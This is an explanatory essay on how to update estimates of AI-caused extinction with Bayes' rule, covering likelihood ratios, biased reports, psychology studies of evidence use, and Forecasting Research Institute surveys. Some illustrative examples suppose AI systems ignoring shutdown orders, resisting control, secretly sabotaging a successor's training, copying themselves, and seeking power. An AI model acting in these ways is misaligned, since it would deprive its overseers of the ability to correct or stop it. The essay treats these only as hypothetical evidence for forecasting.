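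### Signals that work through an intermediate fact

Suppose a model in a laboratory ignores an order to shut down. This signal, S, matters to extinction mainly because it makes it more probable that AI systems will resist human control outside the laboratory. Call that intermediate fact M. If S has no other connection with extinction, then

P(S | H) = Σ P(S | M) × P(M | H)

where the sum runs over the possible states of M, here true and false. The formula for P(S | not-H) is the same, with not-H in place of H.

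For illustration, let M have a 90% chance of being true if extinction is coming and a 50% chance if it is not. Learning M for certain would give a ratio of 1.8. Let the laboratory result have an 80% chance if M is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which is a ratio of 2 in favour of M. Then:

P(S | H) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76

P(S | not-H) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

The likelihood ratio for extinction is 0.76/0.60, or about 1.27, and the reader goes from 5% to 6.3%.

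A signal of this kind can never be stronger evidence about extinction than M itself. Its ratio is a weighted average of the ratio for M being true (1.8) and the ratio for M being false (0.1/0.5 = 0.2). The weights are the probabilities that M is true or false, given the signal and no extinction. Here they are 2/3 and 1/3, which again gives a ratio of 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 ≈ 1.27. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so even an experiment on shutdown orders that proved M couldn't give her a ratio above 1.8.

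Longer chains weaken the evidence quickly. The gap between 0.76 and 0.60 is 0.16, which is (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.5). If she hears only about a cheaper experiment that predicts the laboratory result, again with chances of 80% and 40%, the gap shrinks to 0.064 and the ratio to 1.10.

All this assumes that S and H are independent once we know M, or P(S | M, H) = P(S | M). Someone who already knew whether AI systems would resist control would learn nothing more about extinction from the laboratory result. The assumption fails if, for example, the result frightens governments into acting. Among futures in which AI systems resist control, the result would then be more common in those where humanity survives. If the chance of S given M is 80% when humanity survives and 60% when it does not, and the other numbers are unchanged, the ratio drops to 0.97. The alarming result should then make her very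 slightly less worried.

### Catastrophes of several kinds

"AI causes an existential catastrophe" covers very different stories. People might use AI to build a weapon (misuse), AI systems might seize power against everyone's wishes (loss of control), or people might hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose their say in the future (slow disempowerment). If the stories don't overlap, the probability of a piece of evidence under the whole bundle is a weighted average:

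P(E | H) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ | H)

Each weight is that story's share of the total risk.

Suppose a company releases a model that follows instructions much more reliably than earlier ones. Such a release is less probable in a world heading for a loss of control. It is more probable in a world where people come to trust AI with everything, and in one heading for misuse, because the model will also follow a terrorist's instructions. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the outcome they refer to is an existential catastrophe this century.

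| Outcome | Probability before | Chance of such a model | Probability after (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2.5% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Misuse | 1.5% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Slow disempowerment | 1.0% | 70% | 1.3% |
| Any of the three | 5.0% | 53% | 4.8% |
| No existential catastrophe | 95.0% | 55% | 95.2% |

The overall likelihood ratio is 0.53/0.55, or about 0.96, so the total probability hardly changes. But misuse has replaced loss of control as the largest risk, which should matter a good deal to anyone deciding what to work on.

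Because of the weights, two people can also read the same news, agree on every number in the third column, and change their estimates in opposite directions. If the first person attributes 80% of her total risk to loss of control and 10% to each of the other catastrophes, her ratio is 0.71 and she should be reassured. If the second attributes 60% to misuse and 20% to each of the others, his ratio is 1.24 and he should worry more. They could argue about whether the model is good news when they disagree about which catastrophe is most likely. It helps to keep a separate estimate for each catastrophe and add them up afterwards.

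The denominator is also an average, because "no catastrophe" includes futures where AI progress stalls and futures where it is rapid and goes well.

### Unreliable and interested reports

Readers mostly learn about AI through reports, and a report may be false. Let t be the chance of a report, R, if the event really happened, and f the chance of the same report if it did not. The event is then the intermediate fact, and the likelihood ratio of the report is

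[t × P(E | H) + f × P(not-E | H)] / [t × P(E | not-H) + f × P(not-E | not-H)]

Suppose the event is that a model has secretly sabotaged the training of its successor, and that this has a 50% chance of happening if extinction by 2100 is coming and a 5% chance if it is not. The event would then be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10. If t is 90%, the likelihood ratio of the report depends on f as follows. All the numbers are again illustrative.

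| Chance of a false report (f) | Likelihood ratio | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 34.5% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 30.5% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 15.8% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 8.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |

A false-report rate of 10% removes most of the evidence, because the event is rare and so false reports outnumber true ones in a world where AI never kills everyone. Missed events weaken the evidence much less. If f is zero, the ratio stays at 10 however small t is, because any report must be true.

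In the last row, the source would make the report with the same probability whether or not it was true. A source with a stake in the answer can come close to this without lying outright. Suppose a company calls its new model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. Its reassurance has a ratio of 0.80/0.95 for danger, or about 0.84, which is close to 1. An admission that the model is dangerous has a ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4, because the company had a reason not to make it. Some companies gain from describing their models as frighteningly powerful, which makes their warnings weaker evidence too.

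Selection can do the same to honest research. Suppose an experiment gives an alarming result half the time if models are dangerous and a tenth of the time if they are not, so one alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 5. If a laboratory runs ten independent versions and publishes only an alarming one, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because the chance of getting at least one alarming result is 99.9% if models are dangerous and 65% if they are not. If the other nine results were uneventful and the laboratory had published them too, readers would have seen strong evidence that models are safe, with a ratio of about 1/40.

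An unreliable source can even make people less confident in the claim it supports. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, had 100 people read a summary of a real Paris trial over a man's death. One group put the defendant's guilt at 64% on average. They then read an unreliable witness's testimony that the defendant had threatened the victim, and thought a jury that heard it would put his guilt at 56%. The comparison is a bit loose, because the first number was their own view and the second was their guess about a jury. Still, a fall can make sense if the prosecution would have called a better witness if one existed.

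### How people misjudge evidence

People often don't ask how probable the evidence would be if they were wrong. Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo studied this in 1979 and named it pseudodiagnosticity. They gave participants two facts and two hypotheses, and hid the four probabilities of each fact under each hypothesis. Participants could uncover two of these probabilities. Two probabilities give a likelihood ratio only if they are about the same fact, but the overwhelming majority of participants chose some other pair and drew conclusions from it anyway.

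Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (1981). In their problem, a diver has found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle, and it comes from either Coral Island or Shell Island. On Coral Island, 61% of pots have wide mouths and 52% have curved handles. Students who uncovered only those two numbers would tend to think the pot came from Coral Island. But on Shell Island the numbers are 66% and 58%, so both features slightly favour Shell Island.

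The researchers told the 87 students in the control group the right island after every round, but the share choosing a useful pair rose only from 20% in the first round to 33% in the fourth. The 41 students who chose a useless pair in the third round but still guessed the right island all chose a useless pair again in the fourth. Students in another group had to uncover a third number each time, which completed a useful pair, and the share choosing a useful pair rose from 26% to 71%. Someone forecasting extinction gets neither kind of feedback.

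Medical training doesn't seem to prevent the habit. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment on 65 advanced medical students. A patient with a fever and a rash had one of two invented diseases, which were equally common. The students knew that 84% of people with disease A get the rash, and could look up one more number. They faced this kind of problem twice, and only 11 of them asked both times how many people with disease B get the rash.

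Doherty and colleagues also review experiments in which people did well. When participants could see the probabilities under both hypotheses, they picked the most useful questions. In another experiment, participants thought of good questions themselves when the alternative hypothesis was specific, but not when it was vague. "AI does not cause extinction" is a very vague alternative, so it's worth describing a few futures in which humanity survives before judging a piece of news.

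Psychologists disagree about whether the participants were irrational. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice is largely consistent with the best strategy for picking the right hypothesis. The medical problem shows how this could be true. Suppose each unknown rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% and the symptoms are independent within each disease. A student who looks up nothing more and picks the likelier disease will be right 63% of the time. Looking up the rate of rash in disease B raises this to 64%, while looking up the rate of fever in disease A raises it to 68%. The fever rate leaves both likelihood ratios incomplete, but it is more likely than the rash rate to change the diagnosis.

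So the experiments don't prove that people are hopeless at looking for evidence. But the objection also depends on the student having sensible expectations about the numbers she hasn't seen. It therefore doesn't excuse a person who treats every AI breakthrough as a step towards extinction without considering how probable that breakthrough would be if AI were not going to cause extinction.

A second group of experiments found the opposite problem, that people react too little to good evidence when it comes with irrelevant details. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported this dilution effect in 1981. People made confident predictions about a student's grades when they were told that he studied 3 or 31 hours a week. They became more cautious, sometimes much more so, when they were also told an irrelevant fact, such as how many plants he kept. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood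 ratio of 1, so it should not have changed their predictions.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, measured the effect by asking 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades. The average grade was about 3.0 on a four-point scale. Participants who knew only how many hours the student studied made predictions 0.575 points away from the average. Those who also read details such as that the student played tennis or was cheerful made predictions only 0.315 points away. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had rated each such detail worthless.

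The effect was much stronger when participants expected an interview about their reasoning. Their predictions were 0.11 points from the average when they saw the irrelevant details, compared with 0.62 when they didn't. They worked hard to find meaning in the details, and one decided that a cheerful student must be superficial. Forecasters who have to defend their numbers in public could have the same problem. A report with one important finding and forty pages of background could move them less than the finding alone would.

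But dilution is not always a mistake. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, it happens partly because people normally assume that what they are told is relevant, so they may take a researcher's mention of the plants as a sign that the plants matter. Madsen and colleagues tried to rule this out by having trial witnesses supply the information. In their first study, a reliable witness's testimony about the threats raised belief in the defendant's guilt from 59% to 66%. In a separate group, an unreliable witness added that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes, and belief went from 63% to 61%. But their second study found no significant dilution when the reliable witness gave the useless testimony.

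Irrelevant facts can also strengthen a prediction if they fit a stereotype, as Peters and Rothbart found in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. News about AI is full of details that fit the stereotype of a dangerous machine, so irrelevant details could exaggerate an update as easily as shrink it.

### When nothing happens

The absence of an event is evidence too, and its likelihood ratio is

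P(not-E | H) / P(not-E | not-H) = [1 − P(E | H)] / [1 − P(E | not-H)]

The likelihood ratio for not seeing an event can be far from 1 only if the event was fairly probable under at least one of the hypotheses. Suppose an event has a 2% chance if extinction is coming and a 0.1% chance if it is not. Seeing the event would give a ratio of 20, but not seeing it gives 0.98.

No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed a million people. How reassuring that is depends on whether one would expect such a disaster by now if AI were eventually going to kill everyone. Suppose someone thinks the chance of one by the end of 2026 is 10% in that case and 5% otherwise. If the year ends without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.95. If she puts the chances by 2060 at 80% and 40%, reaching 2060 without one would give a ratio of 1/3 and cut her estimate of extinction by 2100 from 5% to 1.7%. For someone who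 believes dangerous AI systems would do no visible harm until they could win, the lack of smaller disasters so far is hardly any evidence.

A lack of reported incidents is also weaker evidence when incidents are less likely to become public. Suppose the chance of a serious incident at an AI company in a given year is 50% if extinction is coming and 20% if it is not, and that there are no false reports. If 90% of such incidents become public, a year without reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. If companies can keep quiet and only 10% become public, the ratio is 0.97.

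## How likelihood ratios can be set

A doctor can scan people with and without glaucoma to learn how often the scan is positive in each group. Nobody can do this for extinction, because there is no collection of worlds destroyed by AI in which to count the warning signs, so both probabilities in the likelihood ratio have to come from judgment. Forecasters, intelligence analysts and forensic scientists have looked for ways to make such judgments usable.

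### Asking for both probabilities

The simplest method starts with a possible future event, described precisely enough that people will later agree on whether it happened. A forecaster supposes that AI will cause extinction by 2100 and estimates the probability that the event will happen by some earlier date. Then she supposes that AI won't cause extinction by 2100 and estimates it again. If her estimates are 30% and 10% (illustrative numbers), the event has a likelihood ratio of 3, and its absence has a ratio of 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

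She should answer before the event. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended think the ending was more predictable than people who don't know it. If hindsight raises her two answers to 80% and 60%, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.3.

People also tend to give P(H | E) when asked for P(E | H). For example, when asked how probable a deadly AI accident is if extinction is coming, someone may write 1% because they think extinction is very unlikely even after such an accident.

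*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to interview experts about such quantities. Each expert first works alone, giving a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The questions are concrete, such as how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if a certain coding task is the hardest one its AI model can do. But participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that a meaningful estimate needs someone who knows both AI development and the field at risk, and that such people are rare.

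A single ratio can also hide how much a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. The answers are not likelihood ratios, but they would distinguish a person who has seen strong evidence on both sides from one who has seen none. Both might report a ratio of 1, but only the first would have to change her mind if half of the evidence turned out to be wrong.

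### Converting a conditional forecast

Many people find it strange to assume that humanity will die out and then guess what will be in the news in 2030. They find it easier to say what they would believe about extinction if some event happened. This is a conditional forecast, and rearranging Bayes' rule turns it into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = odds(H | E) / odds(H)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 5% and would raise that to 8% if the event happened. The likelihood ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds, 0.087/0.053, or about 1.65.

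A forecaster who puts the probability of AI-caused extinction at 5%, and would raise it to 8% if a certain event happened, should also give the probability of that event, because it allows a check. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present 5%. If she gives the event a 20% chance, her estimate if it does not happen has to be 4.25%. If she says she would stay at 5% in that case, her answers average 5.6% and at least one of them is wrong. If she says she would go up to 30% when the event happens, no estimate for the other case can make her answers consistent, because 20% of 30% is already 6%.

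The same numbers also give the two probabilities needed for the direct method. P(E | H) is 0.20 × 0.08/0.05, or 32%, and P(E | not-H) is about 19%. Showing her both is useful because she may not believe them.

The conversion works badly for people who give very low probabilities, because they round. A sceptic who says 0.1% now and 0.2% after the event seems to have a ratio of 2. If he rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, his real ratio could be anything from 1 to 5.

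### How much an answer is worth

An event can have an enormous likelihood ratio and still be useless as a warning sign, because it will almost certainly never happen. The value of information takes this into account. It starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

u(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for somebody who is certain and reaches its maximum, one bit, at a probability of 50%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the value of a question as the amount by which its answer should reduce this uncertainty on average. In the notation used here:

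value of information = u(P(H)) − P(E) × u(P(H | E)) − P(not-E) × u(P(H | not-E))

A question is worth at most u(P(H)), the amount a forecaster would gain by learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives a percentage that people with different priors can compare. For the reader with a 5% prior, the question of whether AI would break the mathematics record was worth about 1.7% of the maximum.

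### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for good warning signs. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, meaning a fall in the world population below 5,000, and then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change this probability a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

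A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers kept a small set, mostly questions that had scored well in this round or with people standing in for the experts. They asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of these. The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated some of the questions too.

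The table gives the average percentage of the maximum value of information for some of these questions, where the outcome being forecast is extinction from AI by 2100.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, free movement, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 ("administrative disempowerment") | 3.55% | 1.26% |
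| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system by 2070 is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
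| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI ("superalignment success", from the platforms) | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 (from the platforms) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Compute restrictions (from the platforms) | 0.13% | Not asked |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions. However, the researchers had already screened most of the interview questions for informativeness, partly with the same eight people, and had picked the platform questions for popularity. The comparison shows that looking for informative questions is worthwhile, but not how much of the gain came from the interviews and how much from the screening.

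The superforecasters expected even the best question to give them only about 6% of the information an oracle would. Some famous milestones ranked near the bottom of the table. The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from whether AI matches human intelligence by 2040, and popular questions about AI playing chess and making films scored 0.00%.

One superforecaster's answers about administrative disempowerment are detailed enough to convert. This person put extinction at 0.1%, gave the event a probability of 0.5%, and would have raised the estimate to 10% if it happened. The likelihood ratio is

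(0.10/0.90) / (0.001/0.999) ≈ 111

If the event does not happen, the estimate falls to 0.05%, a ratio of about 0.5. The value of information is 25% of the maximum, which matches the figure McCaslin and colleagues report for this respondent.

Working backwards also gives P(E | H) = 50% and P(E | not-H) = 0.45%. So the respondent was implying that if AI causes extinction this century, there is an even chance that administrative disempowerment on this scale happens first, before 2030. That is a very specific belief for somebody who gives such disempowerment one chance in 200, and the respondent might well have revised the 10% after seeing this implication.

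This person's 25% also accounts for most of the question's high score, contributing about three percentage points to the eight-person average of 3.55%. The other seven average only about 0.5%. Three of them would not have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. Similarly, the question about a million deaths is at the top of the table because of one person's strong opinion.

The group averages can't be converted in the same way. On average, the superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment a 16% chance and said it would multiply their risk estimate by 13.4. No one could consistently hold both views, because 16% of 13.4 is more than 2, so the event alone would contribute over twice the total risk. The inconsistency comes from averaging across people who disagree, so the conversion has to come before the averaging.

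### How far to trust these numbers

McCaslin and colleagues warn against giving the rankings much weight. Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts rated each question. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group. No superforecaster put extinction above 1%, while the experts averaged about 17%, so nobody can tell whether the groups differed because of their training or because of their starting views. Many respondents also gave incoherent answers at first, and the survey software had to prompt them to try again.

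The priors were unstable too. In early 2024 the researchers surveyed the superforecasters again, asking about all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions, and seven replied. Their average risk estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four bad events happened and fall by about 70% if none did. But two of the seven had quadrupled their starting estimates since the earlier survey, one from 1% to 4.2%. This raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%, a bigger change than most of the single questions would have caused.

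People may disagree even about the direction of an update. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts would worry more after administrative disempowerment, because a frightening incident could also push governments and companies to take the danger seriously. The authors replied that very few experts had answered, and that these experts might not expect this type of incident to provoke a useful reaction. In another project, the institute had asked a similar group about incidents that kill many people or cause great damage, and the worried participants said they would become less worried. A forecaster needs to consider both effects before giving a ratio.

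The exact wording of the event can matter as much as its subject. Dai and colleagues had eight language models suggest informative questions about 293 events on the prediction market Polymarket, and measured how far prices moved when the answers came in. One market was about whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. A model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Another model asked whether the police would arrest and charge a suspect. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and moved the market by 0.002 bits.

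On average, the best model's questions scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the moment with the largest price movement. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Markets like these also settle within months, and nobody can use price movements to score a question about extinction in 2100.

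### Two camps look for the same question

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, to look for questions that would settle their disagreement. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

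Over two months of argument, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. The odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 0.75, about as much as a single piece of weak evidence would change them. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments in the project.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. One of the strongest questions, which mattered to both sides, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself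 and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to such a finding. The worried group would relax somewhat if years went by without one. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to either side.

Learning the answer to one of the top questions for 2030 should narrow the gap between the two sides by about 5%. For the median pair of participants, that is 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. This is an average over the possible answers, so a particular answer could narrow the gap more.

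People who expected one answer to settle their dispute would already disagree less, so this result is better than it may look for eight weeks' work. The two groups are also very far apart, and moving someone from 0.12% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 200. Much of their disagreement is about dates after 2030. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% and 30%.

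One reader argued that the sceptics' refusal to change their minds is strong evidence against the case for worry, since they have a good forecasting record. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely they were to change their minds if the case was sound. The sceptics doubted that arguments with many logical steps are useful for forecasting, so they probably would not have changed their minds either way. Their refusal would therefore not be strong evidence, even if their doubts are justified.

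### Scoring reports one at a time

Intelligence analysts faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they had to judge from a stream of ambiguous reports whether a war was coming. The CIA tried using Bayes' rule for this in the 1960s and 1970s. Jack Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, explained the procedure in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972). Analysts took each report separately and judged how likely it would be if an attack was coming and how likely if not. The formula then combined these judgments, so the analysts didn't have to. Zlotnick cited psychological research suggesting that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from many.

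Charles Fisk compared this method with ordinary judgment in the Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969, when analysts had to estimate the chance of a major Soviet attack on China. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), Nicholas Schweitzer later described a similar exercise on the chance of war in the Middle East. He reported that the formal method moved probabilities away from 50% faster and further than the analysts' own overall judgments did. It also made them consider how a report could have arisen if their favourite hypothesis was false. But the analysts had trouble scoring the absence of reports, overlapping reports could be counted twice, and a participant could manipulate the result by choosing convenient ratios.

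Updating faster helps only if the probability moves in the right direction, and a few crises are not enough to tell whether the analysts' likelihood ratios were accurate. The Soviet attack never came, so the 1969 trial couldn't test whether the method would have warned of a real one.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested a version of the method with language models on 347 forecasting and research tasks. The model receives one piece of evidence at a time and rates how well it fits each possible answer. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with a prior. With the same evidence, this mostly gave better forecasts than the ordinary method of asking the model to read everything and give a probability. On a set of 60 tasks, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.184 to 0.088. Without the prior, the results were worse than the ordinary method's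 on the main score.

Chen and colleagues also tried halving and doubling the weight of all the evidence, and the scores got only slightly worse. For such questions, starting from a sensible prior and judging each item separately seems more important than getting every ratio exactly right. But the researchers only looked at forecasts up to 60 days ahead, and they had correct answers to score them against.

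### Words instead of numbers

Many people would rather call evidence "strong" than give it a number. Forensic scientists have fixed scales for converting between words and numbers. The 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes calls a likelihood ratio between 2 and 10 "weak support". Ratios up to 100 count as moderate support, up to 1,000 as moderately strong, up to 10,000 as strong, up to a million as very strong, and above a million as extremely strong.

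Forensic scientists can use such large likelihood ratios because they have databases that let them measure how rare a DNA profile is among people who had nothing to do with a crime. Almost all news about AI and extinction would have a likelihood ratio below the bottom of their scale.

The same word can therefore stand for very different ratios. When a model labels evidence as strongly supporting an answer, Chen and colleagues typically assign the evidence a probability of 85% if the answer is right and 15% if it is wrong, a ratio of 5.7, which a forensic scientist would call weak. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an attempt to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, also turns verbal ratings into approximate likelihood ratios. Its experts separately estimate whether a system has each feature, which keeps doubt about whether the feature is present separate from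 doubt about what it would imply about consciousness.

Listeners can misunderstand the words as well. In 2013 Kristy Martire and colleagues found that mock jurors who were told that forensic evidence gave "weak support" for guilt sometimes became less confident of guilt. They apparently took the phrase as evidence against guilt. A forecaster who calls some AI news "weak evidence of danger" could reassure people by accident, so it's better to give the likelihood ratio too.

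Good's decibans give a finer scale for weak evidence. One deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 1.26, and two are about 1.6. Someone who can't decide between ratios of 1.3 and 1.4 can use either, since the difference is smaller than Good thought people could notice.

### A procedure for one person

A person without a research team can set a likelihood ratio in an evening. Suppose the newspaper reader, who puts extinction by 2100 at 5%, wants to know how that estimate should change if an AI system accidentally kills at least 1,000 people in one event before the end of 2028. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

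She begins by writing down how AI might cause extinction and several ways humanity might survive. For example, AI progress might stall, people might keep AI under control throughout, or a terrible accident might frighten governments into adopting strict rules that work.

Next she estimates the probability of the accident in each story. Her estimate is 6% if extinction is coming. For the survival stories, it is 1% if progress stalls, 2% if control works throughout and 9% if strict rules save humanity. She gives these three stories weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, so their weighted average is 3%. The likelihood ratio is 6%/3%, or 2. Without the story about strict rules, the average would have been 1.5% and the ratio 4.

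Then she gives a range for each estimate, 3% to 10% if extinction is coming and 2% to 4% if it is not. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.75 to 5. Because that range includes 1, she isn't sure that the accident should worry her more at all. She can also answer the same questions a week later without looking at her notes. Chen and colleagues do something similar with their models, asking them about each item up to ten times and moving the ratio towards 1 when the answers disagree.

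Finally, she shrinks the ratio towards 1, because she has no record of setting such ratios well. One simple way to do this is to assume a 50% chance that her reasoning is worthless and the accident has no bearing on extinction. Her overall probability for the accident is 3.15%, so she averages each of her two estimates, 6% and 3%, with 3.15%. This lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.5.

This has the same effect as moving her estimate half as far. The accident would raise her estimate from 5% to 9.5% at full strength, but only to 7.3% after shrinking. If 2028 ends without such an accident, her estimate falls to 4.93% instead of 4.85%. The two shrunken estimates average to 5% when weighted by the probability of each outcome, so the discount is consistent with Bayes' rule.

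The 50% is a guess, but she can improve it by using the same procedure on questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether a bill will pass, and checking whether full or half updates would have given better forecasts. A good record on such questions would justify a smaller discount, though it would be only weak evidence of how well she imagines a world on its way to extinction.

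## What AI progress says about the risk

Records and new models make up much of the news about AI, and most of them are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. An estimate of extinction also depends on how dangerous such AI will be once it exists. Take powerful AI to mean systems that do almost any mental work at least as well as the best people, and leave aside disasters that weaker systems might cause. The risk is then a product of two factors:

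P(extinction by 2100) = P(arrival by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100 | arrival by 2100)

The newspaper reader's 5% could be the product of a 90% chance that powerful AI arrives and a 5.6% chance that it then causes extinction. These numbers are illustrative, though both the worried participants and the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Proof that it is coming would raise the first factor to 100% and her estimate to 5.6%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.12. Learning that powerful AI is twice as dangerous as she had thought would raise her estimate to 10%.

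Some news about AI capabilities does bear on the second factor. A model that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid is evidence of what AI could do to people, as well as of how advanced it is. A better score in mathematics is mostly evidence of how advanced AI is, so it can change her estimate for 2100 more than slightly only if advanced AI is more dangerous when it arrives early than when it arrives late.

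### Is fast progress more dangerous?

People who think faster AI progress raises the risk usually argue that it would leave less time to adapt. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, both optimists and pessimists gave this reason in their written answers. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In a November statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), his co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

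Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued nearly the opposite in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He said an early arrival would make coordination easier, presumably because fewer rivals would be in the race, and would make the later stages more gradual, because less spare computing power would have accumulated. If the decisive idea came only after twenty more years of chip-making, its discoverers could immediately run it on an enormous stock of hardware, and the world might go from weak AI to very powerful AI in months.

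The argument about hardware assumes that people would keep building chips at the same rate if AI progress were slower. They might not, because companies buy chips largely in the hope of better AI. Fast progress also attracts new competitors and money for hardware, so it could cause the crowded race that an early arrival was supposed to avoid.

AI could also help with safety research, which would make the time between its arrival and a disaster more useful than the same amount of time today. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes OpenAI's aim of having an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". Whether such a researcher would make faster progress safer depends on whether it advances deep learning or alignment more. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check automatically. Much of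 the research on making models more capable is like that, because a score can measure progress, but safety researchers have no such test for whether a model is hiding its intentions.

So the same record of AI progress should affect people's estimates of the risk differently, depending on whether they think speed raises the danger, lowers it or makes no difference. Experts lean clearly towards the view that speed raises the danger, and they have quantified it.

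### Two scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to consider two scenarios for AI in 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave the following probabilities of a mass-death catastrophe from AI.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
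|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the scenario with rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a mass-death catastrophe to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the scenario with slow progress.

The gap between 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one reflects both how likely powerful AI is to arrive and how dangerous it is once it does. If only powerful AI can cause such a catastrophe, and it is certain to arrive by 2100 in the rapid world but only 50% likely to in the slow one, then the risk after arrival is 10% in the rapid world and 4% in the slow one. Arrival accounts for a factor of two in the fivefold gap, and the remaining factor of 2.5 has to come from something else, such as having less time to adapt.

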